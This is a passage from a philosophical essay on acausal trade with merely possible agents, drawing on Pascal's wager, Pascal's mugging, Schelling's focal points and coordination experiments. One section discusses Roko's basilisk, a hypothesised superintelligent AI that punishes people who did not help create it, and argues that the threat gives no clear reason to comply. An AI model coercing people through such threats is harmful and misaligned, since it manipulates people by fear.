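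An agent can't change before she exists. In Armstrong's example, Omega tells an agent there was a 50–50 chance that someone with radically different and stupid values would have existed in her place. The question is whether she should now do something for those values. Simulations of the two agents, run before either existed, could have struck a bargain that both found profitable. But Armstrong argues that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late" because the agent who exists has had her values from her first moment, and the bargain would not have profited her at any time since.

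*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the recommendations of theories like Wei Dai's as a form of cooperation with one's past self. On this view, someone who pays Omega can be keeping a promise that her past self would have wanted to make, but an agent who complies with a pre-existence deal has no past self who stood to gain from it.

A similar limit applies when a participant in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests that most agents in the universe will be updateless because they will descend from agents who made themselves updateless. If so, many real candidates would pay Omega. But an agent that redesigns itself already knows that it exists, and has no obvious reason to build a successor that ignores this.

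Timing distinguishes trades that otherwise look alike. A and B could have agreed in spring to share the harvest, before the blight struck either field. The lots for Ada's land were drawn sixty years ago, so if Ada is forty, she could never have insured herself against losing. Armstrong's reasoning therefore gives her no reason to help Cora for the sake of Cora′. It also has an awkward consequence for A. If she thought about sharing in spring, she may have a reason to give, but if she first thought of it after the harvest, she was simply lucky and has no such reason.

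Meacham argues that an agent can't be faulted for making herself poorer if her initial credences already included the relevant fact, because she never expected to do better by acting otherwise. If her initial credences are the first ones she actually had, they include her own existence, and Armstrong is right. But Meacham thinks it is arbitrary to privilege those credences. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. These don't include her existence, so an agent who starts from them can't dismiss a pre-existence deal just because it comes too late.

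### Armstrong's exceptions

Armstrong allowed that an agent might accept such a deal if she were unsure whether she was the original or a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies this kind of doubt in general. Suppose a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to be the real chooser or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

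The same reasoning applies to the mugging. If Omega simulates the request whenever the coin lands heads, exactly one agent hears it on either result, the simulation on heads and the real agent on tails. An agent who hears the request can therefore assign a probability of one half to being the simulation. If she cares about what the real agent receives, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as before the toss. Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can lead a causal theorist to the policy that was best beforehand in a wide range of problems, but not in all. The method can fail if a tiny change in the agent's policy makes the other party's behaviour change abruptly.

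They also suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with an accurate prediction of herself even if nobody runs a simulation. Armstrong once argued that the difference between simulating and predicting shouldn't matter, but later thought that argument was wrong. Either way, whatever does the simulating or predicting has to be real. Omega qualifies because it exists however the coin lands. But if B′ is merely possible, any simulation of A that B′ runs is merely possible too, so A has no reason to think she might be in it.

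Armstrong's other exceptions also depend on something real. If a large network of agents had committed to the universal agreement and to enforcing it, joining could be profitable from now on. If modal realism is true, meaning that all possible worlds are as real as this one, an agent who cares about what happens in worlds where she never existed has a reason to trade with their inhabitants. Armstrong counted that as ordinary acausal trade because he saw no philosophical difference between another world and a part of this one that nobody here can affect.

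### Who stays on the list

If Ada rejects Armstrong's argument and admits every possible agent, she could use a rule that Meacham sketches. A "global" strategy assigns every possible agent a comprehensive strategy, and each agent does its part in the global strategy that scores best by an objective ur-prior, which is the same for everybody. He proposed the rule to coordinate different agents, but it isn't yet a trade, because his formula contains a single utility function. If Ada puts in her own, the best global strategy has everyone working for Ada, while Ben′ puts in his and gets one that has everyone working for Ben′.

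To reach an agreement, the agents need a joint utility function that takes account of everyone's wishes, and Armstrong concluded that pre-existence deals would lead them all to maximise the same one. Its weights would come from a universal prior, a probability distribution over all possible agents that ignores which ones exist. Ada would then have no partner to choose, but what she should do would depend on the prior. Suppose it gives equal weight to Ada's values and to those of an agent who wants triangles and never exists. If Ada's resources could produce either 10 units of what she values or 30 units of triangles, and the joint function simply adds the two, she should use all her resources to make triangles.

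Armstrong listed further difficulties, including how the agents could come to share a prior and how much effort each must make to avoid dealing with logically impossible agents. Impossible agents are easy to exclude when the relevant facts are easy to compute. Ada can't calculate how the lots fell in another scenario, but pi is the same in all of them. If she and a would-be heir can both work out the millionth digit, both know which of them is impossible, and the impossible one has nothing to offer. If the calculation is too long for either of them, Ada can't tell whether the other heir belongs on the list. More generally, no farmer can foresee every possible situation, and according to *Embedded Agency*, updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can.

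If Ada accepts only real agents as partners, she doesn't need a universal prior over agents who might never exist, but she does need to know how large and varied the universe is. If it contains nobody like Ben′ or Cora′, she keeps her grain. If it is so large and random that everything physically possible happens somewhere, nearly every possible agent has a real double, so excluding unreal agents hardly shortens her list. Ben′, S and Cora′ are all still on it, with weights that now reflect how common each of them is.

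## Whether rival candidates cancel each other out

For every agent who would reward Ada for giving grain to Ben, she can imagine another who would punish her for it. If these rewards and punishments always cancel out, she can ignore counterfactual agents and doesn't need a list of candidates. Critics of Pascal's wager have made a similar argument about gods since the eighteenth century.

### Pascal's wager and the other gods

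Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to "wager for God", by taking steps towards belief, even for someone who thinks God probably doesn't exist. If God exists, the reward for wagering is infinite, while everything else at stake is finite. So if *p* is the probability that God exists and *f* is the value of wagering when he doesn't, the expected utility of wagering is ∞ × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), which is infinite for any *p* above zero.

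The many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager is that other gods might offer the same reward. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher James Cargile showed how easy it is to add more candidates: for each real number, there might be a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity.

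Rival gods can compete for a wagerer without cancelling her reason to believe in one of them. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan considers a choice between a god who saves only Christians and a god who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected utility, while unbelief has only finite expected utility, so she has a reason to choose either religion over unbelief. The philosopher Jeff Jordan used this to reply to the many-gods objection, since it might still be rational to choose some god and hope it is the right one.

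Duncan puts unbelief on the same footing by adding a god who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mentions a similar god, Michael Martin's "perverse master", who might punish those who follow Pascal's advice and wager for him, and reward those who don't.

If one god offers an infinite reward for an act and another threatens an infinite punishment for it, the two don't cancel out. The act's expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, not zero. The agent therefore can't evaluate the act, so she has no grounds for acting as if neither god existed.

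### Why some gods might count for more

Many defenders of Pascal reply that the gods aren't equally probable. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected utility, an agent should choose the one most likely to pay off. Duncan supports this with an example of two lottery tickets. An urn holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and the other if they draw the white one. If the prize is infinite happiness, the tickets have the same expected utility, but it would be absurd to be indifferent between them.

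Duncan suggests replacing infinity with *H*, a finite number as large as the argument requires. Christianity then has a higher expected utility than unbelief if

*p*c − *p*s > *f* / *H*

Here *p*c is the probability of the god who saves Christians, *p*s that of the god who saves sceptics, and *f* is now the net worldly advantage of unbelief, weighted by the probabilities. Because *H* is enormous, the right-hand side is practically zero. Probabilities of 0.00002 for the first god and 0.00001 for the second would be enough to make Christianity far better.

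Jordan thought that wagerers could dismiss outlandish gods with no tradition behind them. Jordan later argued that wagerers need consider only the hypotheses they regard as live. James Franklin likewise argued that Pascal was addressing worldly Parisians of 1660, for whom only Catholicism and atheism had any real probability. Paul Saka replied that such people knew of Islam, Judaism, Greek and Roman paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined other religions.

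Familiarity is weak evidence that a god exists, because his existence doesn't depend on whether Parisians have heard of him. Familiarity may matter more in acausal trade, because a partner has to model the trader. If each side readily thinks of the other, the dependence *d* may be higher.

William Lycan and Schlesinger appealed to simplicity instead. Scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and an absolutely perfect god is a simple hypothesis because perfection implies all the other attributes that theologians traditionally ascribe to God. Hypotheses about rival gods leave questions open, and answering them makes those hypotheses more complicated. *Betting on God* (1999) argues that this strategy fails, though it offers another solution to the many-gods problem. Duncan's discussion suggests one weakness in the strategy, since he argues that a morally perfect god would not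 deny people salvation because of innocent beliefs. If he is right, simplicity favours a perfect god but not one who rewards only believers.

Simplicity may be more useful to Ada. An agent that wants travellers fed and returns the favour when someone feeds them is a simpler hypothesis than one that wants travellers fed and punishes whoever feeds them. Anyone can invent such an opposite for any candidate, but that is no reason to give it equal weight. An opponent with an ordinary motive is a more serious problem. For example, someone who wants tall ships to pass has as good a reason to oppose a low bridge as a villager has to want one.

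### Gods who reward everyone

In *Many gods, many wagers* (2012), Paul Bartha instead treats the wager as a series of decisions, in which an agent becomes more confident in a god when wagering on that god does better than average. To update each god's probability, Bartha multiplies it by the expected utility of wagering on that god, then divides by the average expected utility of all the wagers, weighted by the gods' current probabilities (Oppy, *Infinity in Pascal’s Wager*, 2018). He accepts only probabilities that return to the same values after a small disturbance, even one that introduces a new god.

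The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal’s Wager* says that "Nice gods finish last". Suppose a jealous god rewards only his own followers, while a nice god rewards everyone. An agent starts with a probability of one half for each and gives salvation a utility of 1. Wagering on the jealous god brings salvation whichever god exists, so its expected utility is 1, but wagering on the nice god brings salvation only if the nice god exists, so its expected utility is 0.5. The agent then multiplies each god's probability by the expected utility of wagering on him and divides by the probability-weighted average, 0.75. This raises the jealous god's probability to 0.5 × 1 / 0.75, or two thirds. It rises to six sevenths after another round and approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

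Ada shouldn't use this rule to decide how probable her candidates are, because Ben′'s scenario doesn't become more probable when she stands to gain from it. But she doesn't need to change any probabilities to explain why the nice god loses to the jealous one. A god who rewards everyone has a *d* of zero, so he adds the same amount to the value of every option and doesn't affect the choice. The jealous god has a *d* of 1 because he rewards only those who wager on him.

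Oppy adds two more kinds of god. One is a member of a jealous cartel, a group of gods who each reward anyone who wagers on any member. If an agent starts with equal confidence in a lone jealous god, two cartel members, a nice god and a perverse god who rewards everyone except those who wager on him, she ends up with all her confidence in the cartel under Bartha's updating rule. Oppy's other god rewards people for virtuously refusing to wager. Bartha's rule doesn't apply to this god, because the rule changes an agent's confidence only through wagers on gods.

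Bartha had already said that other kinds of god might survive his test. The cartel also shows why Ada can't test for cancellation by pairing each supporter of an act with one opponent. If several candidates reward the same act, she has to add up their contributions before comparing the total with the opponents' total.

### What cancellation requires

Suppose Ada is considering an act that costs her *c*. Supporters would respond by doing something worth *b* to her, and opponents would respond by doing something that costs her *b*. For an opponent, *d* is how much more probable the harmful response is if she acts than if she doesn't. Acting is then better than not acting by

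(sum of *wdb* for supporters) − (sum of *wdb* for opponents) − *c*

A reward for not acting belongs in the opponents' sum, because she gives it up by acting. Someone who wants tall ships to pass could therefore count against the bridge by offering a reward, without threatening anyone.

The candidates cancel exactly only if the two sums are equal. With one candidate on each side, the products of prior weight, dependence and stakes must match. Even if the candidates are equally probable and the reward is as large as the punishment, a large part of one candidate's contribution remains if its behaviour depends on Ada's choice and the other's hardly does.

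Suppose Dan′ lives in the same scenario as Ben′ and thinks that gifts make labourers lazy. If he predicts that Ada will give grain to Ben, he might do 20 units of harm to Ada′. The weight and the stakes are the same as for Ben′. But few people would punish a labourer for what her counterpart did in another scenario, so suppose *d* for Dan′ is 0.1. His product is 1 × 0.1 × 20 = 2, while Ben′'s is still 16. Giving the grain is worth 16 − 2 − 10 = 4 more than keeping it.

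Dan′'s *d* would have to be 0.3 to remove Ada's gain, and 0.8 to cancel Ben′'s contribution completely. At 0.8, Ada should keep the grain, because giving it away would still lose her the 10 it is worth to her.

### Small differences and large stakes

A small difference between the two sides can matter a great deal when the stakes are high. Suppose a supporter and an opponent each have stakes of a trillion units. The supporter's weight times its dependence is one in a million, and the opponent's is 1% lower. Multiplying by the stakes gives 1,000,000 units for the supporter and 990,000 for the opponent. The difference of 10,000 units is a thousand times what the grain is worth to Ada.

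The products would have to match to within one part in 100,000 to bring the remainder down to the cost of the grain. If the stakes were a thousand times larger, the products would have to match to within one part in 100 million. Higher stakes therefore make it harder to justify ignoring both candidates.

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks someone for $10 and promises to use magical powers to save 10²⁰ lives if she pays. She gives his promise a probability of one in 10¹⁵, so paying would save an expected 100,000 lives. If she becomes more doubtful, he can promise to save more lives.

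The stranger has promised to save 10²⁰ lives if she pays. She might reply that some other being is just as likely to save that many if she refuses, but nobody has promised that. If the stranger's words make his version even 1% more probable than the reverse, paying still saves about 1,000 lives in expectation. A being with such powers would hardly need $10, which makes his promise less believable, but it doesn't make the reverse exactly as probable.

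The victim can also reply without invoking a rival being. She can argue that the probability she gives the promise should fall at least as fast as the number of promised lives grows. As the Philosophers' Magazine points out about finite versions of Pascal's wager, a small enough probability can offset even a very large reward. She might also cap the value she gives any outcome. If the cap is a billion units, a one in 10¹⁵ chance of any outcome is worth at most a millionth of a unit to her.

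### Roko's basilisk

In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat later known as Roko's basilisk. A future superintelligent AI might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help create it. The AI couldn't affect the past, so the threat could work only through prediction. People would have to help because they predicted the punishment, and the AI would have to carry it out because that was what made them help.

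Critics answer that nobody can know which of many possible AIs to obey. One AI might punish people who didn't help create it, while a rival might punish people who did. Other agents might punish anyone who gives in to threats, and a friendlier successor might reward people for ignoring threats. Even someone who wanted to obey might not know what would help, since making one AI more likely to exist makes others less likely.

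Defenders of the argument reply that the candidate agents aren't equally probable. A person who can't predict a strong chess program's moves can still expect it to value a queen more than a pawn. Similarly, a person who doesn't know an AI's other goals might still expect it to want to exist. Defenders also say that an AI whose goals are the exact reverse of another's is harder to specify, and that AIs created on Earth would probably have correlated goals. More people have thought about the original basilisk than about its rivals, so it may be a focal point, an option that several parties settle on because it stands out.

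The critics are right that the argument doesn't tell anyone what to do, though their examples don't show that the possible punishments balance. Exact equality would be a surprising coincidence, as the defenders say, but unequal probabilities don't show that obedience is the better choice. Suppose an AI that punishes people for not helping is three times as probable as a rival that punishes them for helping, and the punishments are equally severe. If the rival's behaviour depends four times as strongly on what a person does, helping increases that person's expected punishment, so they should not help.

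The chess comparison supports only part of the case. A queen's value is predictable because the rules and aim of chess are known. It may be similarly reasonable to guess that an AI would want to exist, but guessing that it would spend resources to punish people for past choices is much more specific. The basilisk's fame among humans also doesn't show that an AI would carry out the threat. At most, fame makes people more likely to consider the threat, and also more likely to have considered refusing.

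Another objection applies even if there are no rivals. The AI would benefit from people believing the threat, but once it existed, punishing them would only use up resources. People can't model a superintelligence well enough to tell whether it would carry out the punishment, so it could gain their help without punishing anyone. On this view, *d* is close to zero for the original basilisk and probably for its rivals too.

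Defenders respond that agents may be able to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without detailed models of each other. But the agents would then need some other connection, such as a shared way of reasoning. A person and an AI that threatens her may share very little reasoning, so this reply does not show that *d* is substantial.

### Balance, ignorance and effort

People who dismiss rival candidates often confuse three conclusions: that the candidates cancel each other out, that nobody knows whether they do, and that finding out isn't worth the effort.

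Claiming that rival candidates cancel out requires a reason to expect their effects to be equal. Ada has one if she is choosing between red and blue string to tie up the sacks, because she knows nothing that connects either colour with any candidate, and an agent who rewards red string is just as plausible as one who rewards blue. Giving grain and keeping it are not symmetrical in this way, because giving helps Ben and so gives Ben′ a reason to respond.

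Duncan reaches the second conclusion about Pascal's wager. He thinks that scripture gives a slight advantage to a god who favours Christians. But he also thinks that, if the evidence for God is insufficient, a god who rewards people for respecting that fact is less morally objectionable than one who excludes them for it. Both gods seem extremely improbable to him, and he doubts that anyone can estimate their probabilities precisely enough to tell which god is more likely. He therefore finds the wager indeterminate, without claiming that the probabilities are equal.

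Ignorance alone doesn't justify treating them as equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lottery ticket, which will either win or lose but doesn't therefore have a one-half probability of winning. Suppose Ada can say only that the supporters' total and the opponents' total each lie between 990,000 and 1,010,000. Giving away grain worth 10 to her could then be anywhere from 20,010 worse to 19,990 better than keeping it. She can't use ordinary expected-utility theory to choose unless she settles on more precise estimates. She might reasonably keep the grain because she is sure of the loss of 10, but she would need a further rule for deciding under such uncertainty.

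The value of investigating this question depends on what Ada could learn. Suppose she thinks the candidates' net contribution is equally likely to be +20 or −20. Giving the grain would leave her 10 worse off on average, so without more information she should keep it. If she could find out which figure was right, she would give the grain in the first case and gain 10, and keep it in the second. Finding out is therefore worth 5 to her on average, and she should not investigate if doing so would use resources worth more than 5.

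If the possible contributions were +1,000,000 and −1,000,000, the same information would be worth 499,995. High stakes therefore make the question more worth investigating, if an investigation could answer it. Critics of the basilisk who think human reasoning could never reveal what a superintelligence wants can still decline to investigate. Their argument relies on the limits of what people can learn, so they don't need to claim that the possible AIs cancel out.

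Ada is in a better position with Ben′ and Dan′ because she knows people like them and the stakes are modest. Her estimate of the difference between their contributions could be too high by almost 4 without changing her decision to give Ben the grain.

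## Choosing the partner that comes to mind: salience

Ben′ probably occurs to Ada before any other candidate. She sees Ben every day, so she can easily picture him as the owner and herself as his labourer. She can also expect Ben′, who sees Ada′ every day, to make the same comparison. If both choose whoever comes to mind first, they may choose each other without examining a long list of candidates.

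Salience can support a trade only if Y comes readily to A's mind in X and X comes readily to B′'s mind in Y. The first can hold without the second. A farmer may often imagine that her neighbour had inherited a kingdom, but the king in that scenario has a million subjects and little reason to imagine a life spent farming next to her. If she helps her neighbour in the hope that the king helps her counterpart, she is relying on a partner who has probably never thought of her.

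### How salience helps with prediction

Cotton-Barratt proposed that salient counterfactuals make it easier to predict who exists in other worlds and what they would do. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A can reason cheaply about a salient scenario, because it consists mostly of people and circumstances that A already knows.
2. If X is salient to B′, then B′ can reason about A just as cheaply.
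3. A can tell that X is probably salient to B′, and B′ can tell that Y is probably salient to A.
4. Each can therefore be more confident that the other is considering the trade and would return a gift.

The third step depends on why the scenario is salient. A and B′ both know that the blight could have struck either field, so whatever leads A to think of Y should also lead B′ to think of X. But if A thinks of Y only because she dreamt about it, she has no reason to think B′ had a matching dream.

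The fourth step needs more than salience. Let *s* be the probability that B′ thinks of A's scenario, and let *r* be the dependence between their choices if B′ does think of it. If B′ doesn't, the choices are independent. So, as long as A's gift is no evidence about what B′ thinks of,

*d* = *s* × *r*

Salience raises *s*. The other factor, *r*, comes from shared reasoning or accurate prediction, and picturing a neighbour vividly doesn't guarantee either. The grain trade between A and B′ requires a *d* above 0.1, so *r* has to exceed about 0.11 if *s* is 0.9, and 0.5 if *s* is 0.2.

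### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied mutual salience in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails and told them they would win only if an unseen partner named the same side. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. He also asked how they would meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called options like these focal points. Tails would have worked just as well if everyone had chosen it, but people expected one another to choose heads.

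Schelling thought that focal points could survive some conflict of interest, since "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal." In another version of the coin question, one player got $3 and the other $2 if both chose heads, and the amounts were reversed if both chose tails. Even so, 16 of the 22 players favoured by heads chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who would have got more from tails.

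In *Convention* (1969), Lewis used Schelling's idea to explain customs such as driving on one side of the road. People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it and want to do the same if others do. The first time they face a coordination problem, they may pick the salient option because they have no better reason to pick another. Their success then sets a precedent, which makes the same option salient next time. Lewis pointed out that an option could even be salient for being uniquely bad, as long as people notice it and expect each other to notice it.

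Acausal trades set no precedents of this kind, because the traders never learn whether the last one succeeded. In Schelling's games, a player who expects her partner to say heads wins by saying heads, so even a causal decision theorist would say it. But in an acausal trade, A can be certain that B′ is thinking of her and still be better off by 1 if she keeps her grain. Lewis could therefore consistently go to Grand Central Station to meet his twin and then defect against him. A focal point can lead two agents to the same trade, but they have no reason to carry it out unless their choices are connected in some further way.

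Standard game theory doesn't explain why people choose heads, because it leaves out the names of the options. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden tried to explain such choices by starting from how players describe their options.

In Bacharach's variable frame theory, a player can choose only under descriptions that occur to her. Suppose two players must pick the same stone from ten. Two stones are red, and another has a faint scratch. Players who notice only the colours can each pick a red stone at random, which gives them a one in two chance of matching. If everyone who notices the scratch picks the scratched stone, a player who notices it will match only if her partner does too. That rule is better for such players than picking a red stone if the probability that the partner notices the scratch is above one half.

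A trader faces a similar choice between descriptions of a partner. "The person whose great-grandmother once refused to marry mine" might identify exactly one candidate, but it is useless if that candidate has never heard the story. "My labourer, if he were the owner" may be less exact, but both sides are more likely to think of it.

In Sugden's theory, each player has her own private way of labeling the options, but both know roughly how people tend to label them. The players then look for a rule that would serve them best if both followed it. For example, if they are asked to name any flower, each might choose the one that most people think of first. Sugden and Bacharach also developed the idea of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect of you?" A functional decision theorist asks a similar question about a decision that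 two agents share. But team reasoning is easiest when both players want the same outcome, and traders want partly different outcomes because each has to give something up.

### Experiments with matching

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who simply answered questions with people who tried to give the same answer as a partner. When asked for any positive number, about 11% of the first group wrote 7, their most common answer, while 40% of those trying to match wrote 1. When asked for a year, few people in the first group named the current year, but about 61% of those trying to match did.

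These people were looking for an answer that their partner would also look for, rather than just writing down whatever came to mind first. Ada should similarly be wary of choosing a candidate just because she thought of him first. She would do better to ask whom she would choose if she wanted that candidate to choose her.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), tested what happens when players differ slightly over which match they prefer. In a Chicago version with hypothetical payoffs, each player chose between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building. When either match was worth $100 to both players, 90% chose the Sears Tower. When one player would get $101 instead of $100 for matching at the tower, and the other would get $101 instead of $100 for matching at the AT&T Building, only about 60% chose the tower. When the higher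 payoff was $110, about half did.

The paid version used the labels X and Y, with X the more salient. As their *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”* shows, the players never learned whom they were playing with, and won nothing if their choices differed. Crawford (2008), in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, gives the results:

| Player 1's and player 2's payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of a match |
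|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the players' payoffs differed by only ten cents, they matched less often than if they had tossed coins, and most chose the option that paid their partner more. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the option that paid them more, and they still matched less than half the time.

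Crawford explains the results with a model called level-k thinking. A level-0 player acts on instinct and slightly favours the option that pays him more. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player does the same for a level-1 player. Suppose a level-0 player chooses the option that pays him more 52% of the time. If player 1 is a level-1 player, she expects player 2 to choose X 52% of the time. In the ten-cent game, X is then worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 to her and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, so she chooses X. By the same reasoning, a level-1 player in player 2's position chooses Y, and they fail to coordinate. When the difference is a dollar, Y is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88 to player 1, so both players switch to the option that pays them more and again fail to coordinate.

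In this model, a level-1 player and a level-2 player always match in the games with unequal payoffs, but two players at the same level never do. If 70% of players are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, a random pair matches 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, which is close to the observed rates. But the model predicts the switch correctly only if the level-0 player's bias lies in a narrow range, between about 0.505 and 0.545. It also predicts that everyone chooses X when the payoffs are equal, but only 76% did.

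Still, the model shows how two agents can reason identically and fail to coordinate because their positions differ. Exact reversals avoid this problem because A and B′ both have the good harvest in their own scenarios, so they face the same choice. If the reversal is inexact, as when one side could grant freedom and the other could pay a ransom, the two sides may prefer different terms and might fail to coordinate even if they reason similarly.

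The experiments don't establish how often this would happen. Schelling's players coordinated better when their interests conflicted than players in the X and Y games did, though his samples were small and informal. Other experiments suggest that people coordinate better when each claims part of a sum than when they choose between fixed divisions of it. Raising the stakes helped people match when their payoffs were equal, but not when the payoffs were unequal.

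### Why people might feel they owe more to neighbours

People commonly feel less obliged to help strangers than neighbours, and less still to help people in distant countries. Cotton-Barratt conjectured that trade with counterfactual agents could explain this. A person can more easily imagine changing places with someone in her own community than with someone in a very different one. She also expects the counterpart of someone in her community to find the reversed scenario more salient. She can therefore be more confident that the trade works, which gives her more reason to help.

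Suppose the giver loses 1 unit of value by helping and the recipient gains 10. Let *r* be 0.5 for everyone, and let *s* be 0.9 for a neighbour's counterpart and 0.1 for a distant stranger's. Then *d* is 0.45 for the neighbour and 0.05 for the stranger, so only the neighbour's *d* is above the required 0.1. If the stranger gained 30 from the same help, *d* would only have to exceed about 0.03, and the giver should help the stranger too. On this account, distance weakens an obligation, but a great enough need can make up for it.

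Cotton-Barratt thought that changes in society could make some counterfactuals more salient, and so change how much people help each other. He considered this something like a testable prediction, but said he hadn't worked out the details of a test. Such a test would be difficult because affection, concern for reputation and the hope of future favours also tend to weaken with distance. One possible test would change salience on only one side. A vivid novel about a remote village might make a landlord sympathise with the villagers, but it gives them no reason to think of him. If he feels much more obliged to help them after reading it, sympathy is a better explanation than trade.

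Evidence from matching games gives the conjecture mixed support. For *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination*, Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) recruited 308 Swiss Army officer candidates in two waves. Some saw a photograph of a classmate they had got to know over a four-week course, while others saw one of a stranger. Each then tried to give the same answer as the person in the photograph, for 30 Swiss francs.

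When candidates had to name a year, closeness raised the chance of a match from 24% to 43% in the first wave but made no difference in the second. It had no clear effect when they had to name a number or a Swiss town. In another game, candidates had to choose one of three slices of a pie, and the white slice stood out. When all three slices paid the same, closeness reduced the chance of a match from 52% to 40% in the first wave. When the white slice paid less than the others, candidates in both groups matched about a third of the time, as they would have by chance.

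Closeness can make it harder for two people to make the same choice, possibly because people who know each other well may see more options as salient. Two friends might think of many places to meet, while two strangers would think only of the station. Gächter and colleagues caution against general conclusions until others have replicated the results. The strangers in the photographs were also mostly young Swiss people like the candidates, and nobody had to give anything up. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would treat someone from a very different community, but it counts against assuming that closeness always helps people coordinate.

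### Agents who share no culture

Most of these focal points depend on what people have learned from each other. Grand Central Station is no help to an agent who has never heard of New York. An alien might have coins without a custom of naming heads first.

Crawford uses level-k thinking to describe how people respond to unfamiliar situations. He accepts that, with enough experience, they may learn to predict each other and settle into a stable pattern. But an acausal trader gets no feedback, so her hundredth trade is as much of a guess as her first. At best, she can borrow expectations from ordinary life, where she sees how people respond.

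Agents without a common culture might still share mathematical or structural ideas, such as that 1 is the smallest positive whole number. But even people from the same country don't reliably choose 1. Among the officer candidates paired with strangers in the first wave, the most common number was 7. Their chance of matching was under 9%, compared with about 5% if they had chosen at random from the 21 numbers named. Local knowledge helped them much more than arithmetic. When they named a town, their chance of matching was 46%, compared with about 17% for a random choice among the six towns mentioned. Most of them named Bern, the Swiss capital, where the course took place.

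Very different agents might rely more on arithmetic because they would have nothing else in common. But they would still have to agree on which structure mattered. One might consider 0 the natural starting point, and another might think in shapes instead of numbers. Bacharach asks which descriptions occur to the other player, and that is much harder to answer about an unfamiliar mind.

Reversing two people's positions twice leads back to the start, a structural advantage that doesn't depend on culture. If Ada swaps positions with Ben, she arrives at the scenario where Ben′ owns the land, and if Ben′ swaps positions with Ada′, he arrives back at Ada. The rule "choose the agent most like me" may not lead back to Ada, because the agent most like her may be more like someone else, just as the town nearest to a village may be nearer to another town.

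But only agents who think of the swap can get this advantage. Ada and Ben′ are likely to think of it because they live in nearly the same village, speak the same language and know the same people. Their scenarios have no causal connection, but the two share almost all the background that makes a focal point work. A triangle-maker in another universe shares very little of that background with anyone on Earth, so Schelling's results support Ada's trade with Ben′ much more strongly than they support trades between universes.

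### Salience in Ada's table

Under the salience principle, Ada should trade with Ben′ and give her sacks to Ben. The distant landowners in S are less salient to her, and they have little reason to think of one woman with ten sacks. Cora′ is more salient than they are, because people in both scenarios may remember that lots once decided who got the land. But the draw was sixty years ago, and Ada and Cora′ have fewer daily reminders of it than Ada and Ben′ have of each other.

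Ada's estimates of *d* already reflect these differences. Suppose *r* is 0.8 for all three candidates, and the probability of thinking of Ada is 1 for Ben′, 0.625 for Cora′ and 0.125 for S. Their values of *d* are then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, as in Ada's table, where Ben′ has the highest expected return. If she then gave Ben′ extra credit for being salient, she would count his salience twice.

Salience is therefore partly an input to expected value, which also depends on prior weight and the size of the benefit. A trader who considered only salience could give up more than she should expect to get back. If the weight of Ben′'s scenario were 0.5 instead of 1, Ada's expected return from him would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8, which is less than the 10 she would give up. She should then keep the grain, even though Ben′ would be just as salient as before.

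Salience can also raise *d*. The formula for expected value takes *d* as given, but *d* depends partly on how both sides choose their partners. If Ada and Ben′ each have ten equally suitable candidates and choose at random, *d* is at most 0.1. If both instead look for the most salient candidate, and each is the most salient to the other, *s* rises to 1 and *d* could be as high as 0.8, raising Ada's expected return from at most 2 to as much as 16. Neither can achieve this alone, because Ada gains nothing by looking for the salient candidate if Ben′ chooses at random.

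She can also use salience to decide which candidates to examine. She can start with the few who come to mind, check whether they would think of her too, and calculate expected returns only for those who would.

### Ties and descriptions

If Ada has two labourers, Ben and Tom, whom she knows equally well, their reversed scenarios may be equally salient. In his scenario, Ben′ also has two labourers, the counterparts of Ada and Tom, and may think of changing places with either. If he picks one at random, *s* falls from 1 to 0.5 and *d* from 0.8 to 0.4. Ada's expected return from him falls to 8, so a trade that would have gained her 6 now loses her 2. The same is true of Tom′. A further difference, such as which labourer has worked there longest, might break the tie, but only if Ada and both candidates would think of using it.

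Ada can also change which candidate is salient by describing herself differently. If she thinks of herself as Ben's employer, she thinks of Ben′. If she thinks of herself as a landowner with a good harvest, she may first think of a landowner whose harvest failed. The candidates themselves haven't changed, so salience fails the test that a new description shouldn't change the answer. This failure does no harm if both sides use the same description. But if Ben′ describes himself as an employer and Ada describes herself as a landowner, he looks for her while she looks for somebody else.

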